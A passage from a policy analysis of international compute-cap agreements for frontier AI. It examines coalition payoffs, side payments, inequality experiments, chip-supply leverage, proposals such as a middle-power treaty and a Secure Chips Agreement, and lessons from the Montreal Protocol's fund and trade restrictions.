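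| | Exemptions | Payment of 29 | Payment of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading investor | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Host investor | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Each of ten non-investors | +5 | +7.1 | +6.4 |
| All twelve states | +57 | +71 | +71 |

Investors do equally well with exemptions or a payment of 36. Non-investors do better by making the payment, keeping 6.4 instead of the 5 they would keep with exemptions. This is because exemptions weaken the cap and payments don't.

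Getting ten governments to pay is difficult because one that refuses keeps its full benefit of 10 if the others cover its share. With a bill of 36, the other nine would pay 4 each and keep 6. That is still better than having no cap, so they might well go ahead without the tenth. But each of the nine then has the same incentive to refuse.

States stop refusing to pay only when the cap would fail if any remaining payer dropped out. If the bill is 29, that happens with three payers, because two would pay at most 20 between them. Each of the three pays about 9.7 and keeps 0.3, while the other seven states keep 10 each. This arrangement is stable, but it is hard to see which three governments would volunteer for it. All ten states could instead agree in advance that the cap takes effect only if every one of them pays, which would make each of them essential from the start. That agreement would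 work only if the others would really abandon the cap over one missing payment of 2.9, and each of them would have a good reason not to.

The bill could also be higher than 29. That figure compares the cap with no cap, but a state deciding whether to leave compares membership with staying outside while the others continue. For the leading investor the two comparisons are nearly the same, since a cap without it would have little point. But if the leader's restraint alone would spare the host 12 of its 21 units of harm, the host could get those 12 by staying outside and renting out its data centres as before. Keeping the host in would then take 26 units instead of 14. The total bill would rise to 41, and at least five non-investors would have to pay. If all ten paid, they would keep 5.9 each.

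Exemptions don't solve this problem either. They gave the host 2 units for joining, but if the weaker cap still spared it two-thirds as much harm from outside, it would get 8 by staying out. The smaller investor can therefore be the more expensive one to keep relative to its size, because the cap could survive without it. (Whether non-investors have anything the investors want is a separate problem, and the poorest of them clearly can't send the United States money.)

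### Broad or deep?

An agreement can be broad, with many members, or deep, with strict limits. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order in which states join affects how deep an agreement becomes. Reluctant states that join at the start help set the rules and keep them weak. The final agreement can be deeper if the most eager states start alone and admit others as those states come to want more cooperation.

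Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them comes from assuming that every member must accept the same policy. If members may have different obligations, a reluctant state can join with easy obligations without changing anyone else's.

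Consider three states that each have 100 units of compute and would double it next year without a limit. The strictest growth limits they would accept are 10 percent for state A, 20 percent for B and 60 percent for C. If each builds as much as its limit allows, next year looks like this:

| Agreement | A | B | C | Total | Largest single stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share one limit, C stays out | 120 | 120 | 200 | 440 | 200 |
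| All three share one limit | 160 | 160 | 160 | 480 | 160 |
| All three have their own limits | 110 | 120 | 160 | 390 | 160 |

Admitting C makes the total worse if all states share a single limit, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect, but improves it if states have separate limits, as Gilligan would expect. Earlier treaties used both kinds of obligation. The Washington treaty allowed Japan less tonnage than the United States, and the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

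The trade-off looks different if the danger comes from the largest training run rather than the total stock. The last column shows how much compute a single state could put into one run. This figure improves whenever C joins, and stricter limits on A and B do not change it. Negotiators who want to limit the largest runs should therefore be willing to loosen the rules quite a lot to get the leading builders in, and should care much less about a state that could never build a frontier model. Separate limits also change the states' ranks, which complicates agreement under the net-gain rule. A and B might refuse to grow by 10 and 20 percent while C grew by 60, even if they had been happy with those limits when everybody shared them. Unequal obligations make it easier to satisfy states with unequal costs, but can make it harder to satisfy rival states.

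### Unequal players and a shared disaster

The coalition models leave out whether people accept an agreement they consider unfair, but laboratory experiments test this. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known of these experiments.

Forty groups of six students played a game for real money. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group's fund reached €120, everybody kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 percent chance that they all lost everything.

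The researchers fixed the contributions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups every player gave €2 a round. In the unequal groups three players gave €4 a round and the other three gave nothing, so the game continued with three "poor" players who had €28 left and three "rich" players who had €40. In half the groups, players could also announce how much they intended to contribute, though nobody had to keep to it. These are the shares of groups that reached the target:

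| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 50% | 70% |
| Unequal players | 20% | 60% |

Inequality made disaster more likely, but most of the difference disappeared when players could communicate. Successful groups tended to even out the players' wealth during the game, with the rich players giving more from early on.

The payoffs may explain why the unequal groups struggled. After three rounds the fund held €36 in every group, so it needed another €84. If all six players gave €14, a poor player would finish with €14, the same as they would average by giving nothing and taking a 50 percent chance of losing their €28. If the players evened out their wealth instead, each rich player would give €20 and each poor player €8. The rich would then finish with €20, the same as they would average by risking their €40. Everyone gains from any division between these two, but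 the rule that looks fairest to one side leaves the other with no gain. Announcements may help players find a division in the middle before they run out of rounds.

The percentages are rough because each condition had only ten groups. Even if announcements had no effect, a gap as large as two versus six successes in ten would appear by chance about one time in six. The general pattern is plausible, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

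Manfred Milinski, Torsten Röhl and Jochem Marotzke studied rich and poor players in a similar climate game in *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor can be catalyzed by intermediate climate targets* (2011). The rich were willing to make up for missing contributions by the poor if the group also faced intermediate targets and risked losses for missing them. An agreement on compute could include something similar, such as a yearly review with consequences for falling behind, to give rich members a reason to act before the final deadline.

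Inequality of wealth seems to hinder coordination more than inequality of ability. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* describes a game in which pairs of players had to reach a contribution threshold together. Pairs with unequal endowments failed significantly more often, apparently because one player expected both to give equal amounts and the other expected both to give equal proportions of their endowments. When the players had the same endowment but one player's contributions were more productive, they mostly gave equal amounts and did not fail more often.

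Theory also suggests that some kinds of inequality can help. In the model from *Social dilemmas among unequals*, cooperation is impossible if one player has nearly all the resources, but if players differ in productivity, full cooperation may require giving more resources to the most productive. This is similar to Finus and McGinty's result without payments, where it helped if the states that could cut most cheaply also had the most to gain.

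The players in these experiments differ from governments in ways that matter for a compute cap. Tavoni's students all had the same figures for the target, the deadline and the probability of disaster. Governments disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and how much compute that would take. A rich student also gained nothing from staying richer than the others, whereas the leading investor in the twelve-state example gains 25 units from a cap that fixes its rank. Finally, each student decided alone, but a finance minister who wanted to give up half of what the country had would first have to convince the ministry that owned the data centres.

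The rich students had kept their money only by contributing nothing in the early rounds, which makes the experiment a better match for compute than it might seem. Pakistan's complaint at the United Nations was essentially about a similar history, in which the leaders built freely and the limits would arrive once they were ahead. In the laboratory, groups tended to overcome that problem when the rich contributed more, and early. In the twelve-state example, however, the states that built least pay the states that built most, and no experiment described here tested whether people would accept that.

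## What could each side pay, withhold or threaten?

The ten non-investors in the twelve-state example could pay for a cap because the sums were small. Real non-investors could hardly compensate the biggest American technology companies, which will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Governments without much compute would have more influence if they could withhold something the builders need, but the builders could do the same to them. For either side, the most powerful things to withhold are advanced chips and the machines that make them, which come from the same few countries.

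### Markets, minerals, electricity and chips

A large market gives its government some influence over foreign companies. Access to the European market has changed how big American technology firms behave, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. But a compute cap would require much more of a company than a privacy setting for European customers, which it can add without changing its plans for the next model. If Europe shut the company out, Europeans would also lose its models.

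Some of the poorest states could withhold minerals, but they have less leverage over AI compute than their share of mining suggests. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price roughly doubled when it suspended exports in 2025. However, most cobalt goes into batteries, and AI chips need very little of it. China, an investor state, has the strongest position in minerals because it dominates processing, which is more useful to control than mines.

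Sites and electricity are harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while the United States added only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. They compare a bloc of host countries to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give hosts some influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

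The comparison with OPEC also suggests hosts could profit from a cap. OPEC raises the price of oil by limiting output, and hosts that agreed to limit chips could charge more for computing time. A host acting alone would have much less influence, because it would lose revenue and developers could build elsewhere. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India would all be better places to build than the United States if American projects took a year longer. If Finland refused, a company would lose only the difference between Finland and its next choice.

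A few middle powers (countries with advanced economies or important industries, but no realistic chance of leading in AI) supply things that American builders can't quickly get elsewhere. The timings here are rough, because companies keep stocks and the United States makes some chips and memory itself:

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When American construction would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most leading AI chips | Within months |
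| South Korea | The fast memory attached to AI chips | Within months |
| Japan | Wafers, chemicals and production equipment | When stocks ran out |
| Netherlands | Machines that print advanced chips, and their servicing | Gradually, as old machines failed and new factories went without |
| Germany | Optics for the Dutch machines | After the Dutch machines became scarce |

Cutting off the supply of new chips would work like a growth cap, because existing data centres would keep running. If a country's stock of compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, it would have 40 percent of what it expected after one year without new chips, and 16 percent after two. No other group of states without a leading AI industry could do anything comparable.

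### A middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

The researchers behind *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concluded that middle powers are largely unable to make a superpower stop if they act alone. They then designed an agreement for acting together, which does not need the United States or China to join at the start. It would work in five steps:

1. Members join a system of limits and inspections like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.
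2. The agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.
3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to states outside, and imports of AI services from them.
4. If an outside state continues dangerous AI research, members respond together, moving from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
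5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

As more states joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. The researchers hope that each superpower would eventually see joining as a way to put severe pressure on its rival, and that the last holdouts would then give in.

The population threshold would be hard to reach. The European Union, Japan and Britain have about a quarter of the world's GDP but only 8 percent of its people. The European Union and India could meet both conditions without any other members. Without India, the three rich members would need several of the most populous developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. At the United Nations, India and Nigeria both defended the freedom to build AI, so two of the countries that would add the most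 people are among the least likely to sign.

The 20 launch countries of the Call for Control, the September appeal published by the President of Finland, have roughly 15 percent of world GDP and 6 percent of world population. Even if all of them moved from asking for tests and incident reports to threatening an embargo, their combined share would be too small for the agreement to take effect.

### Could the members bear the cost?

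The third step would hurt members immediately, because their companies would have to give up the best American and Chinese models while American and Chinese companies kept using them. Members would need to believe that preventing superintelligence was worth several years of falling behind.

Retaliation could harm them more. Brookings expects that Washington might respond even to a modest attempt by middle powers to build their own AI capacity. It could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. An agreement designed to stop American AI development would presumably provoke all of these measures and others.

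The United States has already shown that it can quickly restrict access to AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

Fear of such measures already affects European policy. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes commitments that European governments made to avoid higher American tariffs and export controls, including agreements to buy large volumes of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States. A government that buys chips to avoid a tariff is unlikely to start an embargo over the same chips unless it becomes far more worried about AI.

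In the twelve-state example, the leading investor loses 15 units under the full cap and the host loses 14, so sanctions would change their minds only if each stood to lose more than that from them. Suppose each of the ten non-investors would also lose 5 units by imposing the sanctions. Each would gain 10 if the threat worked and lose 5 if it failed, so the threat would be worth making if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success.

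If the investors refuse anyway, each non-investor could save 5 units by quietly dropping its sanctions, and the investors know this. The agreement would make the threat more believable by fixing the penalties in advance and having members impose them together. But the United States could still offer one member a tariff exemption and threaten another with the loss of military protection. The researchers who designed the agreement accept this weakness and have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

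The right of self-defence gives most members little extra leverage. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run is one. Several likely members are also NATO allies of the United States. A threat to bomb an American data centre would be hard to believe from a country that relies on American troops for its defence.

### Would the key suppliers join?

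The Netherlands and Germany signed the Call for Control, and the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris declaration, according to the Dutch government. South Korea and Taiwan are on neither the September launch list nor the Paris list, though Taiwan is not a UN member, so its absence is weak evidence of its views. Neither text contains trade restrictions, so signing either one is very weak evidence that a government would withhold chips or the machines that make them.

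The suppliers have made stronger commitments to the United States. By September 2026, Japan, South Korea and the European Union were among the 24 signatories of the US-led Pax Silica. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter warning that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported on the letter, could not establish whether the department would send it. A treaty to cut off American AI developers would conflict with those expectations.

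American law and technology also limit what the suppliers could do. Some US export rules cover chip-making equipment that companies build abroad with American technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping to American customers, but the United States could respond by halting production of those machines. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply positions for pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

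Advice to use these positions more aggressively generally has a goal other than limiting compute. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers pool their control of key supplies to gain access to frontier AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further and says middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chip-making tools to China if the United States denies them that access. This threat might well frighten Washington. But if middle powers used it to demand a compute cap and the United States refused, carrying it out would defeat their purpose by giving China more compute.

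For now, members of the agreement would lose a lot for an uncertain result, and the countries whose membership matters most are closely tied to the state they would be pressuring. This could change quickly after a serious accident. But the agreement would still work only if AI chips remained hard to make elsewhere, and the United States and China are both trying to produce more at home.

### Chips for states that accept rules

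Investor states could offer the same supplies as a reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would sell large numbers of advanced AI chips only to states that follow agreed safety rules. A new international agency would help write the rules and check compliance. A state that broke the rules would lose access to the chips but could regain it by complying again.

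The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry tracks who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Sellers record each transfer, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. These might confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together, or require several parties to approve a large training run.
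4. Members stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to states outside the system.

Belfield argues that this could work with the active participation of only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers can't avoid the rules for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restrictions would also not affect most of the electronics industry, since Belfield and colleagues estimate that advanced AI chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

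The Secure Chips Agreement would let a state keep training bigger models as long as it met the safety rules. Members could later add a compute limit to those rules, and the agreement would already have a way to enforce it.

Chip access is a stronger incentive for a host investor than for a country with no data centres, which has no chips to replace. Without a steady supply of replacements, Abu Dhabi's data centres would lose most of their value within a few years. In the twelve-state example, the host could get 12 units of avoided harm by staying outside a cap that the leader had joined. But if the members also refused to sell it chips, it would lose its 35 units of returns despite staying outside, and end up at −23. Joining leaves it at −14, so it joins without payment. A public stake therefore gives a government a reason to oppose a cap, but also makes it easier to coerce.

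Belfield concedes that importers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the arrangement, and that others might call it unfair for the same reasons as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might see it as hostile. Belfield replies that existing American controls give China no way to regain access, and the agreement would. (In practice American policy has moved back and forth. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 and later reversed the decision.)

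Smuggling is a more serious problem than it seemed in 2024, when Belfield described it as relatively small. If smuggled chips now provide about a third of China's compute, as the estimate above suggests, a registry would be missing many chips from the start. Making chips independently is still difficult. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips in 2026 at only 1 to 2 percent of American production.

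The biggest obstacle is that the United States, as the leading chip supplier, would have to want the limits. Japan or the Emirates might accept limits to keep getting American chips, but other states can't use access to those chips to persuade the United States.

MIRI's 2025 draft starts with the two leading builders, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by these two states could attract nearly every other state. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use sanctions where those incentives failed. MIRI's *Summary* also mentions restrictions on assets and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could be effective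 even if some states did not join.

This is plausible for most countries, which have few chips and no way to make more. It would be less reliable against a determined latecomer, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was against India, Pakistan and Israel. The annotations to the draft by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies add North Korea, which joined the treaty and later left. They also claim that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If so, a treaty that failed with four countries would not be good enough.

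### What the ozone fund paid for

The Montreal Protocol, which every UN member state eventually joined, is the best precedent for combining payments with trade restrictions.

Rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries switch to substitutes. By the end of 2025 they had pledged $5.14 billion. The fund had approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, including customs training and help with writing laws.

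For 2024–26, the members set a budget of $965 million, of which $525.6 million was new money and most of the rest came from earlier contributions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* divides the new money among rich and formerly communist countries:

| Contributor | Share of new money | Annual contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $38.5 million |
| Japan | 13.6% | $23.8 million |
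| Germany | 10.4% | $18.1 million |
| United Kingdom | 7.4% | $13.0 million |
| France | 7.3% | $12.8 million |
| All others | 39.3% | $68.9 million |

Contributors don't always provide what experts say is necessary. In November 2026 they were negotiating the budget for 2027–29, which now also has to pay for cutting hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that the members approved $695 million, which is 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need if the two figures count the same things.

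Even so, fairly small sums seem to achieve a lot. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) puts the funding for the first stage of national hydrofluorocarbon plans at $174.5 million for 91 countries, or less than $2 million each on average. Almost all parties have met their first targets. Cheaper substitutes were also becoming available, so this doesn't show that the money caused the reductions.

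### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that had not joined. From 1990, members could not import the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members either. Members also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the Protocol.

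The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on AI services from non-members would be similarly hard to extend to products made using those services, because customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car.

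It is hard to say how much of the Protocol's membership came from the money and how much from the trade restrictions. China and India initially stayed out, objecting to the cost of substitutes, and joined in 1991 and 1992, after the fund was created, which suggests the money mattered. But India joined only about six months before the export ban, so the trade restrictions may have mattered too. Taiwan could not join the Protocol or get money from the fund, but it followed the rules, partly to avoid the trade restrictions.

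Barrett, whose coalition model appeared earlier, has argued elsewhere that the trade restrictions were central to achieving full participation. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023), from an institute that campaigns for faster cuts in these chemicals, credits the fund with much of the Protocol's success. The two claims are compatible because the report is mainly about countries meeting their obligations after joining. Together, they suggest that the trade restrictions made it expensive to stay out, while the fund helped developing countries afford to join.

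The countries that had used most of the chemicals paid into the fund, and those that hoped to use more received the money. A similar fund for compute would therefore pay latecomers such as Nigeria to accept limits, but it would do nothing to persuade the United States. In the twelve-state example, by contrast, non-investors paid investors.

Shared computing time might be worth more to latecomers than cash. One percent of the world's compute is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Renting them for a year at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $3.5 billion, roughly ten times the ozone fund's recent annual budget. Sharing computing time would also address Bangladesh's request for affordable access and the Congo's fear of an "intelligence divide". It would not satisfy a government that wanted to own its data centres, because the owners could withdraw access.

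The effect of the trade restrictions also depended on which countries had already joined. The Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so outsiders stood to lose most of the market from the start. The middle-power agreement would require members with only a fifth of world GDP and no particular share of compute. With only that minimum membership, its members could be giving up more trade in AI than the states they were trying to punish.

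### When non-investors become hosts

The groups of investor and non-investor states have stayed the same so far, but negotiations could take years, and many governments are being advised to build AI infrastructure. Forethought recommends that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models, and suggests that they also invest heavily in the companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and other democracies to share the construction of this infrastructure, which would bring hosts tax revenue and more say over how AI develops.

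According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates has already traded some hope of technological independence for privileged access to American AI, using its capital and energy to get good terms. The country now has an income to protect and an American partner it would not want to offend.

A government can host data centres without committing much public money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections and to avoid subsidies, since data centres that can get power are profitable enough without them. If a cap closed its data centres, a government that followed this advice would lose mainly tax revenue. India would lose even less tax from the closure of some foreign operators' sites, because it has offered those operators a 20-year tax holiday.

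Middle powers would have much larger stakes if they built a frontier model together. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that governments would have to pay for such a project because capital markets in middle powers are too shallow. Brookings suggests that a joint effort on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, partly from common European borrowing. If governments raised even a fraction of that, countries that now have little to lose by supporting a cap would have a good deal to lose.

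The effect of hosting on support for a cap depends on whether the new data centres add to the world's compute or replace construction in the leading state. Suppose each non-investor in the example acquires data centres that raise its lost returns from 2 to 10, and the other figures stay the same. These are the net gains from the full cap:

| | No new hosts | Hosts add new compute | Hosts take compute from the leader |
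|---|---|---|---|
| Leading investor | −15 | −15 | +65 |
| Host investor | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Each of the other ten | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| All twelve states | +71 | −9 | +71 |

If the compute is additional, each of the ten still supports the cap, but their combined gain of 20 no longer covers the investors' loss of 29. If the compute comes from the leader, the leader has so much less to lose that it supports the cap too. The last column is more realistic than it may seem, because chips are scarce and one installed in Finland can't also be installed in Texas. But American companies would own many of the new sites, so much of the return would still go to Americans.

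Hosting also gives governments more influence over the rules. A host can inspect, tax or shut down a data centre. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty's two-member council might admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". A state with several large data centres would have a better claim to a seat than one with none. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly expects a joint project to give its members more weight in global AI governance.

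A government can also use its influence to ask for something other than limits. Forethought thinks middle powers should demand a temporary pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but its main aim is for them to keep their access to frontier AI. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, warns that middle powers left behind by AI could have an incentive to hinder its progress. Offering them data centres and access would weaken that incentive, which could also reduce their support for a cap.

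Hosting data centres would probably affect which cap these governments would accept more than whether they would accept one at all. As hosts, they would prefer a training cap to a stock cap, and they would have the legal authority to help enforce it. Supporters of a stock cap would therefore do better to seek commitments before construction of the new data centres begins.
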